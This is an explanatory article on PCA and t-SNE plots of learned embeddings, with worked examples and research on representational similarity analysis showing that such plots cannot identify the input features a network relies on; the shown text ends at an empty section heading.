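# What t-SNE and PCA plots of learned embeddings cannot show about input features

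## How are PCA and t-SNE plots of embeddings made?

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, as it computes its output. An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of entries, so people who want to know what a network has learned commonly reduce each embedding to two numbers and draw one dot per input. Principal component analysis (PCA) and t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) are two standard ways to do this.

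PCA dates back to work by the statisticians Karl Pearson, in 1901, and Harold Hotelling, in *Analysis of a complex of statistical variables into principal components* (1933). It was practical only for tiny datasets until electronic computers became available (Jolliffe and Cadima, *Principal component analysis*, 2016). In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues report that the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find comes from a 1960 study of 48 turtle shells. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), modifying a method that Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002.

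### From input to plotted point

A plot of embeddings has three stages:

$$x_i \;\longrightarrow\; z_i = f(x_i) \;\longrightarrow\; y_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, n)$$

Here $x_i$ is the raw input, for instance the pixels of one photograph. An input feature is any measurable part or property of the input, such as a single pixel, a word or a watermark. The encoder $f$ is the network, or the part of it up to a chosen layer, and its output $z_i$ is a vector of $D$ numbers. The plotting method gives each $z_i$ a position $y_i$ on the page. The same inputs have different embeddings at different layers, so the plot depends on which layer is chosen.

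PCA and t-SNE take in the $n$ vectors $z_i$ and nothing else. The pixels or words, the weights of the encoder and the labels of the inputs play no part in computing the positions. Colour comes last: once the dots are in place, the person making the figure paints each one according to some label. Van der Maaten and Hinton are explicit about this for their own figures, where the class of an image determined its colour or symbol but not its coordinates. Methods that do use labels exist. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, looks for a projection that pulls labelled classes apart. But PCA and standard t-SNE are not among them, so if the colours separate, the plotting step did not use the labels to separate them. (The encoder may have done so, if its training used the same labels.)

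De Bodt and colleagues call the two-dimensional picture an "embedding", but note that the vectors from a pretrained network are often called embeddings too. Van der Maaten and Hinton call the picture a "map". Here, "embedding" always means the vector $z$, and "plot" means the picture. A group is a clump of dots that a viewer sees in the plot. A cluster is a set of points that a stated rule or algorithm puts together. A class is a set of inputs that share an externally supplied label, such as "dog".

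Papers often use "cluster" for all three, although the difference can matter even within one article. In the review by de Bodt and colleagues, the colours on a plot of Wikipedia paragraphs mark clusters that the HDBSCAN algorithm found in the two-dimensional plot itself. On their plot of human genotypes, the colours mark classes, in this case the population each person belonged to.

### PCA

PCA looks for the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and draws the embeddings as seen along the top two.

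The first step is to centre the data by subtracting the mean embedding $\bar z$ from every $z_i$. The second is to form the covariance matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^{\top},$$

a $D \times D$ table whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The third step is to find the eigenvectors of $S$, the directions $a_k$ of length one that satisfy

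$$S a_k = \lambda_k a_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D \ge 0.$$

The reason for using eigenvectors is short. The variance of the data along a unit direction $a$ is $a^{\top} S a$. Maximising that quantity while holding the length of $a$ at one leads to exactly this equation, and the variance along the solution equals $\lambda$. So $a_1$ is the direction of greatest variance, and $a_2$ is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to $a_1$. The last step projects each centred embedding onto the two:

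$$y_i = \big(a_1^{\top}(z_i - \bar z),\; a_2^{\top}(z_i - \bar z)\big).$$

The entries of $a_k$ are the loadings of component $k$, which are the weights it gives to each coordinate of the data passed to PCA. The variance explained by the plot is the share of the total variance captured by its two axes, $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)$.

Four made-up embeddings with three coordinates each are enough to see all of this happen. Their mean is (3, 3, 1).

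| Input | Embedding $z$ | After centring | Plotted point $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5, 1.5) | (2, 2, 0.5) | (2.83, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1.5) | (−2, −2, 0.5) | (−2.83, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 2, 0.5) | (1, −1, −0.5) | (0, 1.41) |
| 4 | (2, 4, 0.5) | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (0, −1.41) |

The eigenvalues are 16/3, 4/3 and 1/3. The first component has loadings (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the second (0.71, −0.71, 0), and together they explain 20/21 of the variance, about 95%. The third coordinate of the embeddings has a loading of zero on both components, so it does not affect the plot.

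Loadings make PCA readable when the data are measurements with known meanings. Jolliffe and Cadima analyze nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. All the loadings on the first have the same sign, so it represents overall size. On the second, the three length measurements have negative loadings and the six height and width measurements have positive ones, so it describes shape. That study applied PCA directly to the input features, without an encoder. When PCA runs on embeddings, each loading belongs to a coordinate of a network layer, such as coordinate 417, and nobody has measured what that coordinate stands for.

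The share of variance that two components explain varies widely between datasets. De Bodt and colleagues report 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, and 49.1% for preprocessed gene-activity data on 23,800 mouse brain cells. It is good practice to print each component's percentage on its axis. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so two programs may draw mirror images of the same plot. Multiplying one coordinate of the data by ten changes the components, because PCA ranks directions by raw variance. To keep the choice of units from affecting the plot, analysts divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before running PCA.

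### t-SNE

t-SNE computes a similarity for every pair of embeddings and another for every pair of dots on the page, then moves the dots until the two sets of similarities match closely. It does not project the embeddings onto the page. Analysts often run PCA first to reduce the number of dimensions, which saves time and removes some noise; van der Maaten and Hinton reduced theirs to 30. Any information PCA discards cannot affect the t-SNE plot.

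**Similarities between embeddings.** For each embedding $z_i$, t-SNE centres a Gaussian bell curve on it and converts distances to the other embeddings into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp\!\left(-\lVert z_i - z_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}, \qquad p_{i|i} = 0.$$

The term $\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert$ is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of picking $j$ as a random neighbour of $i$, when closer points are more likely to be picked. Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$, which controls how quickly this probability falls with distance.

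The user does not choose these widths directly. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, defined as

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i},$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure in bits of how widely the probability spreads over the other points. If thirty neighbours shared the probability equally and all other points had none, the perplexity would be exactly 30, which is why people describe it as an effective number of neighbours. For every point a search then finds the width $\sigma_i$ that produces the chosen perplexity. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the best-fitting width is unique. Points in crowded regions end up with narrow curves and isolated points with wide ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range; Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How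 to Use t-SNE Effectively*, call the setting a guess about how many close neighbours each point has, and show that the picture can change a good deal with it.

The probability $p_{j|i}$ generally differs from $p_{i|j}$, because the two points have different widths. t-SNE averages them into one number per pair:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

Dividing by $2n$ makes all the $p_{ij}$ sum to one. With a single width for the whole dataset, an embedding far from all the others would have tiny similarities to them, and its position in the plot would hardly affect the loss. Averaging prevents this by giving every point a total similarity of at least $1/(2n)$.

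**Similarities on the page.** For the dots, t-SNE uses a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

Switching from a Gaussian to a t-distribution on the page addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. More generally, a point in a high-dimensional space can have many others at a moderate distance, too many to fit at the corresponding distance from its dot on the page. The t-distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, meaning it falls off more slowly. Before normalisation, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a separation of about 2.1 under $\exp(-d^2)$ and about 10 under $1/(1+d^2)$. Moderately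 dissimilar embeddings can therefore sit far apart on the page, and gaps open up between groups.

**Matching the two.** The mismatch between the similarities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The divergence that t-SNE minimizes penalizes separating close neighbours much more than placing distant embeddings together. If a pair has $p_{ij} = 0.01$ and $q_{ij} = 0.0001$, the plot has separated close neighbours, and the pair adds 0.046 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If the values are reversed, the plot has placed distant embeddings close together, and the pair's own term is about −0.0005. This second error is penalized only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and a higher value for one pair leaves less for the others. As a result, t-SNE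 preserves close neighbourhoods much more strongly than any other structure in the data.

The dots start from some initial layout and move by gradient descent, a procedure of many small steps that each lower $C$. The gradient for one dot is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j}(p_{ij} - q_{ij})\,(y_i - y_j)\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}.$$

Each step goes against the gradient, so dot $i$ moves towards dot $j$ when the pair is less similar on the page than in the data ($q_{ij} < p_{ij}$), and away from it when the pair is more similar on the page. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs.

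They started from a small random cloud and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which they called early exaggeration. The $q_{ij}$ must still sum to one and cannot match the inflated values, so the procedure mainly fits the largest similarities. This pulls close neighbours into tight clumps, and whole clumps can move through the empty space between them to better positions. Later implementations often start from an informative layout, such as the PCA plot, instead of a random one. The starting point matters because $C$ has many local minima (arrangements that no small step improves), and different starts can lead to different minima.

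t-SNE's loss function depends on the positions of the dots only through the distances between them, so rotating the finished plot doesn't change the loss. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning of their own, and t-SNE has no loadings. Unlike PCA, standard t-SNE also doesn't produce a formula for computing an embedding's position in the plot.

Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) in 2018. Like t-SNE, it pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes the groups more compact.

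### How interpretability papers use the plots

*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example. It studies small transformers trained on cellular automata, grids of cells in which a fixed local rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbourhood. The paper's theory predicts that the first layer of the network gathers the neighbourhood and the second looks up what followed the same neighbourhood earlier. One figure shows t-SNE plots of the network's internal vectors at successive stages, in two rows, one coloured by neighbourhood configuration and the other by output value. Dots with the same configuration come together after the first layer, and dots with the same output come together after the second layer's attention step. The paper uses the figure to illustrate structure that its probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from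 embeddings) had already identified, and it also tests the mechanism by blocking the network's attention to the relevant cells.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses PCA to plot a language model's internal states. The experimenters injected each of 100 concepts at each of ten positions and averaged the internal states over repeated runs. They then ran a separate PCA for each layer and coloured the points by injection position. Below a certain layer, the colours largely overlap. At that layer, they separate into ten groups, one per position, in all three models shown.

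*Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) uses both methods to plot embeddings of 600 video clips, coloured from negative to positive sentiment. It also supports the visual impression with a measurement on the embeddings themselves. Sentiment scores differed by an average of 0.950 between a clip and its ten nearest neighbours, compared with 1.896 when the labels were shuffled.

Many papers use these plots to check what a network has learned. In an appendix to *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2024), Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that plot a network's learned vectors with t-SNE or UMAP. They say the articles do this to verify that the network "is extracting the correct features". They compiled the list to document the practice, so it doesn't show what share of papers follow it, but the examples range from medical imaging and music to deepfake detection. The reasoning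 is that a network that has learned to tell its inputs apart should place them in different regions, and that a plot should show the separation.

Draganov and Dohn tried this reasoning on a network partway through training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They plotted its embeddings at four moments. The network classified more than 90% of the digits correctly at three of them and only 72% at the other. Colleagues who looked at the plots picked out the one made at 72% accuracy about half the time. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the plots carried some information about accuracy. But the test was informal, and about half the answers were wrong even though the question was much easier than identifying which features the network was using.

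## Why can the input features not be read off the plot?

PCA and t-SNE receive only embeddings, so a plot can show something about the input features only if the embeddings carry that information. They may carry it, since the encoder computed them from the inputs, but encoders that use different input features can place the same inputs at exactly the same distances from one another. Both plotting methods work from those distances, so they draw the same picture for all of these encoders, and nobody can tell from the picture which one produced it. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would lead to the same observations, and the features an encoder uses are non-identifiable from the plot in this sense.

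### Both methods use only distances

For t-SNE this follows from the formulas. The embeddings enter only through the distances $\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert$, including in the search for the widths $\sigma_i$. After that, the method works with the similarities $p_{ij}$ and a starting layout. Two sets of embeddings with the same pairwise distances therefore give the same plot if the settings and random seed are also the same. Van der Maaten and Hinton note that SNE, the 2002 method they modified, can run without vectors. Their example is word-association data, which record how likely people are to produce each word in response to a given word. Those probabilities can replace $p_{j|i}$.

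PCA's recipe starts from coordinates, so the same claim needs a short proof. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between embeddings $i$ and $j$, $r_i$ for the mean of the squared distances from $i$ to all $n$ embeddings (itself included), and $m$ for the mean of the $r_i$. Then the inner products of the centred embeddings are

$$q_{ij} = (z_i - \bar z)^{\top}(z_j - \bar z) = -\tfrac12\left(d_{ij}^2 - r_i - r_j + m\right),$$

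so the distances alone determine the $n \times n$ matrix $Q$ of these products. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) sets out the rest as an algorithm called classical multidimensional scaling: find the eigenvectors $u_k$ of $Q$, with eigenvalues $\omega_k$, and use $\sqrt{\omega_k}\,u_k$ as the coordinates of the points.

These are the same coordinates that PCA gives, as *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) shows in a few lines. Stack the centred embeddings as the rows of a matrix $\tilde Z$, so that $Q = \tilde Z \tilde Z^{\top}$ and the covariance matrix is $S = \tilde Z^{\top}\tilde Z/(n-1)$. Multiplying $Qu = \omega u$ by $\tilde Z^{\top}/(n-1)$ gives

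$$S\,(\tilde Z^{\top}u) = \frac{\omega}{n-1}\,(\tilde Z^{\top}u).$$

Each eigenvector of $Q$ with a nonzero eigenvalue gives a principal direction, and the positions along it are $\sqrt{\omega}\,u$. Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the embeddings together leaves $Q$ unchanged, so the plot can change only in the arbitrary sign of each axis or, if two components have equal variance, by a rotation between them. If an analyst first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the plot depends on the distances between the rescaled embeddings.

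### Three encoders with one plot

Suppose we have four photographs of animals and describe each by three input features: $s$ is 1 if the animal has stripes, $w$ is 1 if the photograph has a watermark, and $t$ is 1 if the camera was tilted. The photographs with watermarks are exactly those of striped animals, so stripes and watermark are confounded. Encoder A responds to stripes and ignores the watermark, encoder B does the opposite, and encoder C gives the two equal weight. The last row shows a fifth photograph that is not in the original collection.

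| Photograph | $(s, w, t)$ | A: $(3s,\ t)$ | B: $(3w,\ t)$ | C: $(1.5(s+w),\ t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 5 (added later) | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

The three encoders agree exactly on the first four photographs. The variance is 3 along the first coordinate and 1/3 along the second, and the two coordinates have zero covariance. The first principal component therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, and PCA draws the same rectangle for all three encoders, with corners at (±1.5, ±0.5). The distances alone are enough to draw this rectangle. The squared distances between different photographs are 1, 9 and 10, every $r_i$ is 5, and $Q$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1, which give coordinates of ±1.5 and ±0.5.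 t-SNE would also receive identical numbers from the three encoders.

PCA loses nothing here because the embeddings are two-dimensional and the plot preserves every distance between them, so the ambiguity does not come from reducing the number of dimensions. That reduction adds a separate problem, and *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) proves several results on how t-SNE can lose structure present in its input vectors.

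An encoder uses stripes if its output changes when the stripes change and everything else stays the same. We can test this by comparing $f(x)$ with $f(x')$, where $x'$ is the same photograph with the stripes added or removed. The four photographs contain no such pair for stripes or for the watermark, but they contain two for tilt, since photographs 1 and 2 differ only in tilt, as do 3 and 4. Someone who knows which dot belongs to which photograph can see that the dots in each pair are one unit apart and conclude that the encoder responds to tilt.

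Other mixtures of stripes and watermark also fit the plot, besides stripes alone, watermark alone and an even mixture. Any encoder with first coordinate $3(\alpha s + (1-\alpha)w)$ produces the same four embeddings, for every value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$ the coordinate is $6s - 3w$, so a watermark moves a photograph away from the striped side. The plot is therefore compatible with a watermark that has a strong positive effect, no effect or a negative effect.

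*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same thing could happen with ordinary objects. Glossy balloons resemble light bulbs in both shape and reflectance, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both. For such objects, a system that registers only shape and one that registers only reflectance can have very similar representational geometries. The paper also reports experiments with trained networks, which the next section covers.

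A philosophical holist could reply that the distances between embeddings are the representation, because an internal state gets its content from its relations to other states. Encoders A and B would then represent the four photographs in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that a holist should still care which inputs are chosen, because two systems can match on one set and differ on another. They add that holism leaves out what researchers often want to know, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by shape or by reflectance. Holism therefore doesn't help people who plot embeddings to check that a network has learned the right features.

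### What more data can settle

The fifth photograph shows a striped animal without a watermark. On the existing PCA axes, its dot coincides with the dot for photograph 3 under encoder A and with the dot for photograph 1 under encoder B, and it lies halfway between those two dots under encoder C. A reader who knows which dot is new can therefore tell the three encoders apart using this one photograph.

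Without that knowledge, the plot does not show whether the encoder was A or B. Both encoders give a rectangle with two dots on one corner, and the two rectangles are mirror images. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, either encoder could have produced the same unlabelled plot.

Other encoders also remain possible after the fifth photograph. Let encoder D compute $(3sw,\ t)$, whose first coordinate is nonzero only when stripes and watermark occur together. D matches B on all five photographs. A sixth photograph, with a watermark and no stripes, would distinguish them, because B maps it to (3, 0) and D maps it to (0, 0). If the encoder is known to be linear, the fifth photograph is enough, because it determines $\alpha$. Without such an assumption, determining the encoder's output for every combination of the three yes-or-no features requires testing all eight combinations,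 and thirty such features have more than a billion.

A million more photographs of the original kinds would fill in the four corners of the rectangle but leave A, B, C and D just as hard to distinguish. New data help only if they break the correlation between the features in question.

Dujmović and colleagues give a demonstration that uses two mathematical functions in place of networks, each taking inputs with two features. One function bases the similarity of two inputs on the straight-line distance between them, and the other bases it on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The two functions produced highly correlated geometries on a first dataset of 100 inputs in two clumps, centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). The correlation was low when the clumps were centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8) instead. The centres are 9.9 units apart in both datasets, but the angle between them is about 76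 degrees in the first and zero in the second, so distance and angle are confounded only in the first.

Real collections usually contain a few images with one feature but not the other, but these are easy to miss in a plot. Suppose 500 photographs have both stripes and a watermark, 490 have neither, and 10 have only stripes. Encoder A separates them by stripes, putting 510 dots on one side and 490 on the other, while Encoder B separates them by watermark, putting 500 on each side. A viewer sees two groups of about the same size in both plots, and can tell which feature separates them only by checking where the ten stripes-only photographs fall.

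A viewer who can look up the photograph behind each dot may notice that one side is all striped animals and suspect that the encoder uses stripes, or may notice the watermarks and suspect those. But looking up the photographs does not confirm either suspicion unless the collection includes some that differ in one feature and match in everything else. The tilt pairs above meet that condition only because the example has three features. Two real photographs taken at different tilts would also differ in background, lighting and framing, so researchers usually have to make matched pairs by altering inputs, as a later section describes.

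### What PCA's loadings refer to

When PCA runs on raw features, as with the fossil teeth, its loadings can be read directly. For the four photographs, with no encoder, the first component has loadings (0.71, 0.71, 0) on stripes, watermark and tilt, and explains 67% of the variance. The second has loadings (0, 0, 1) and explains the remaining 33%. A photograph's score on the first component is $0.71(s - 0.5) + 0.71(w - 0.5)$, so the loadings show how much each input feature contributes to its position.

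Biologists use this property when they apply PCA to gene-activity data. They can read a component's loadings as a "meta-gene", a set of genes that tend to be active together (Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*).

Loadings of this kind describe the photographs, not the encoder, so they would be the same whether the photographs later went through A, B or C. The three encoders differ along the third component of the raw data, whose loadings (0.71, −0.71, 0) stand for more stripes and less watermark. This component has zero variance because no photograph in the collection has stripes without the watermark or the watermark without stripes.

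When PCA runs on the embeddings instead, the first component has loadings (1, 0) for all three encoders, although the first coordinate of the network's output, which has the loading of 1, tracks stripes in A, the watermark in B and a mixture in C. More generally, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that the axes of an embedding space, unlike those of an input or label space, do not correspond to quantities the user knows.

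The plot also does not show which coordinates of the network matter. Rotating encoder A's embeddings by 45 degrees gives the encoder $\left((3s - t)/\sqrt2,\ (3s + t)/\sqrt2\right)$. All distances and the PCA plot stay the same, but the loadings of the first component change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and each coordinate now responds to both stripes and tilt.

Neuroscientists describe this result in terms of tuning, the way a neuron's response varies with a property of the stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that the tuning of a population of neurons determines its representational geometry, but that many different sets of tuned neurons can have the same geometry. The geometry therefore doesn't determine whether few or many neurons carry the information about a distinction. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't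 depend on the stimulus, the geometry does determine how well a decoder could recover that distinction from the population. So the full set of distances between embeddings is evidence of what information is available in them, but not of where in the network that information is or which properties of the input supplied it.

### From a component back to the input

To connect a PCA axis to the input features, one needs to know how the encoder responds to them. A photograph's score on component $k$ is $y_k(x) = a_k^{\top}(f(x) - \bar z)$. Holding the component and the mean fixed, the chain rule gives

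$$\nabla_x\, y_k(x) = J_f(x)^{\top} a_k.$$

The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ has one row per embedding coordinate and one column per input feature, and each entry is the rate at which that coordinate changes with that feature. The vector $a_k$ holds the loadings. Their product gives how much a small change in each input feature moves the plotted point. With raw data there is no encoder, so $f(x) = x$ and the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The gradient then equals the loadings, so the effect of each feature can be read directly from them.

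Suppose stripes, watermark and tilt are strengths that can vary continuously between 0 and 1. The first component is $a_1 = (1, 0)$ for all three encoders, but the gradient of its score is (3, 0, 0) for A, (0, 3, 0) for B and (1.5, 1.5, 0) for C. This gradient is the product of $a_1$ and the encoder's Jacobian, and the plot shows neither. PCA computes $a_1$ in the course of making the plot, but the Jacobian has to come from the encoder.

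A linear encoder, $z = Wx$, is the easy case. Its Jacobian is $W$ at every input, so $W^{\top}a_k$ is a single list of loadings on the input features that holds everywhere, but computing it requires knowing $W$. Encoders A, B and C are all linear, and the plot still cannot distinguish them. Estimating $W$ by regressing the embeddings on the raw inputs does not remove the same confound, because any weights on stripes and watermark that add up to 3 fit the four photographs perfectly.

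Svensson and colleagues built a linear map into the model so that the embedding could again be linked to the input features. They started from scVI, a variational autoencoder for gene-activity data, in which an encoder compresses each cell's measurements into a short vector and a decoder reconstructs the measurements from it. According to *Interpretable generative deep learning*, one cannot identify which genes influenced a particular cell's representation with scVI's usual nonlinear decoder.

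Svensson and colleagues replaced the decoder's neural network with a linear function and trained the model on 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. They could then link one coordinate of the embedding to two genes that matter in early development, *Pou5f1* and *Tdgf1*, and another to the genes for beta globin, a component of red blood cells. However, the reconstruction error was larger than with the neural network. The decoder's weights also show only how the reconstructed gene activity changes with a coordinate. How the coordinate changes with the genes depends on the encoder, which is still nonlinear.

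For a nonlinear encoder, the gradient usually varies from input to input. For example, encoder D's first coordinate is $3sw$, so the gradient of the first component's score is $(3w, 3s, 0)$. At photograph 1, which has neither stripes nor a watermark, the gradient is $(0, 0, 0)$, and a slight change in any one feature does not change the score. At photograph 3, which has both, the gradient is $(3, 3, 0)$, so no single list of loadings describes D correctly at both photographs. The zero gradient at photograph 1 is also easy to misread as showing that D ignores stripes and watermarks, but adding both together would move the photograph by three units.

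The same difficulty arises in kernel PCA, which doesn't use a neural network. It applies PCA after a nonlinear map that the analyst specifies only through a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, point out that the original variables are lost because only a table of pairwise similarities remains. They differentiate the kernel with respect to each variable at each data point, then rank the variables by the size of the resulting movement along the components. This works because the analyst has the kernel's formula and the original data, not just the plotted points.

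### Why t-SNE's axes do not help either

t-SNE has no loadings, so there is no $a_k$ to multiply by the Jacobian. And because any rotation of the plot is equally good, "further to the right" does not stand for more or less of anything in particular, although a property of the inputs may happen to increase in that direction in one run.

The input features cannot be read off a t-SNE plot even when every number passed to t-SNE has a known meaning. In *Optimising the FRB Search Pipeline for the Northern Cross Radio Telescope* (2026), a study of software that searches for fast radio bursts, each dot in the t-SNE plot represents the outcome of one software configuration, described by a set of standardised metrics. According to the caption, the plot's "axes are unitless and not directly interpretable". PCA on the same metrics would have produced loadings that each correspond to a named metric.

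*siVAE* (Choi, Li and Quon, 2023) describes a trade-off in gene-activity data. t-SNE, UMAP and variational autoencoders tend to group cells of the same type more tightly than PCA does, but analysts then need separate work to find out which genes are behind the arrangement. When the vectors come from a neural network, analysts have to trace the arrangement back through both the plotting method and the encoder. Correlating positions in a t-SNE plot with the embedding coordinates, for instance, would at most identify a coordinate such as number 417, not the input features behind it.

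## Do trained networks that use different features produce the same geometry?

Encoders A and B gave identical embeddings because each was a one-line formula and every photograph had both stripes and a watermark or neither. Trained image networks that use different features can also produce similar geometry, even though they have millions of weights and real photographs vary in many ways. Dujmović and colleagues trained networks to classify images from a single pixel and compared their embeddings with those of an ordinary network. When the researchers chose the pixel positions suitably, the distances between embeddings matched the ordinary network's about as closely as two ordinary networks' distances match each other.

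### How to compare two geometries

The comparison relies on representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. A researcher presents the same $n$ inputs to two systems and records each system's activity for every input as a vector. Within each system, the researcher then computes the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives one $n \times n$ table per system. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, with each pair of inputs counted once:

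$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\big(d^{(1)}_{ij},\; d^{(2)}_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j.$$

The distance may be Euclidean or one minus the Pearson correlation between the two vectors. The correlation between the tables may be Pearson's or a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which uses only the order of the distances.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that RSA does not require matching units between systems, so researchers can use it to compare one animal with another or a brain area with a layer of a network. Some have gone further and taken a high score as evidence that two systems work in the same way. People make a similar inference from plots when they reason from an arrangement of embeddings to the process that produced them.

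The animal photographs show how it can fail. Encoders A and B give the same six distances between the first four photographs, so their RSA score is 1. The fifth photograph, which has stripes and no watermark, adds four distances. Its distances to photographs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 3.16, 0 and 1 under A, but 0, 1, 3 and 3.16 under B. The Pearson correlation between A's and B's distances over all ten pairs is about 0.01.

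Dujmović and colleagues have names for both halves of this example. A mimic effect occurs when systems that process their inputs very differently end up with similar geometries. A modulation effect occurs when the similarity between two systems depends on which inputs the researcher chose. The distance-based and angle-based functions described earlier come from their first study and show both effects. In formulas, the two similarities are

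$$\kappa_1(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \kappa_2(x, x') = \frac{x^{\top}x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}.$$

Each formula gives the inner product of two transformed inputs, so each corresponds to an encoder. The encoder for $\kappa_1$ maps inputs into an infinite-dimensional space, while the encoder for $\kappa_2$ only moves each input onto the unit circle.

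### Networks that classify by one pixel

The second study used VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, with 5,000 training images per category. Every network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of labelled photographs.

Dujmović and colleagues first trained a normal network on the unaltered images. They computed the median distance between each pair of categories, using the network's embeddings of 100 test images per category at the last convolutional layer. They then looked for ten pixel positions, one per category, whose distances from each other on the image correlated with the distances between the categories. If the normal network placed ships close to airplanes, the pixel for ships should be close to the pixel for airplanes. A search program tried random positions, kept any set whose distances had a rank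 correlation above 0.70 with the category distances, and adjusted it until the correlation passed 0.90.

After fixing the positions, the experimenters added the matching pixel to every image and trained a new network on the modified images. They also trained networks with pixel positions whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances. Each condition had ten different sets of positions.

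| Network | Accuracy without the pixel | Accuracy with the pixel | RSA score with the normal network, without the pixel | RSA score with the normal network, with the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel positions mirror the geometry | near chance | perfect | low | near ceiling |
| Positions uncorrelated | near chance | perfect | low | much lower than ceiling |
| Positions negatively correlated | near chance | perfect | low | much lower than ceiling |

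The ceiling is roughly the score that two normally trained networks reach with each other. The normal network was equally accurate with and without the pixel, so it did not use the pixel. The other networks depended on it entirely. An earlier version of the work, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), describes their accuracy without the pixel as "statistically at chance", which is 10% for ten equally common categories. So the distances in two networks matched even though one recognised ships by how ships look and the other by the position of a dot.

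Two results count against the objection that the networks shared most of their processing up to the last convolutional layer and differed only in the classifier on top. Dujmović and colleagues argue that this would not explain why the score fell when they moved the pixels to other positions. If the pixel network had kept the normal network's features, the two should also have agreed on unaltered images, which lack the pixel, but the scores on those images show that they did not.

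CIFAR-10 images of the same category vary a great deal, so the experimenters scored the networks on 50 test images, choosing the five in each category whose embeddings best matched the category's average. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of these images, only 100 contain two images from the same category. The near-ceiling score is therefore mainly evidence about how the categories are arranged relative to one another, and much less about how images are arranged within each category.

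### The same effect with brain recordings

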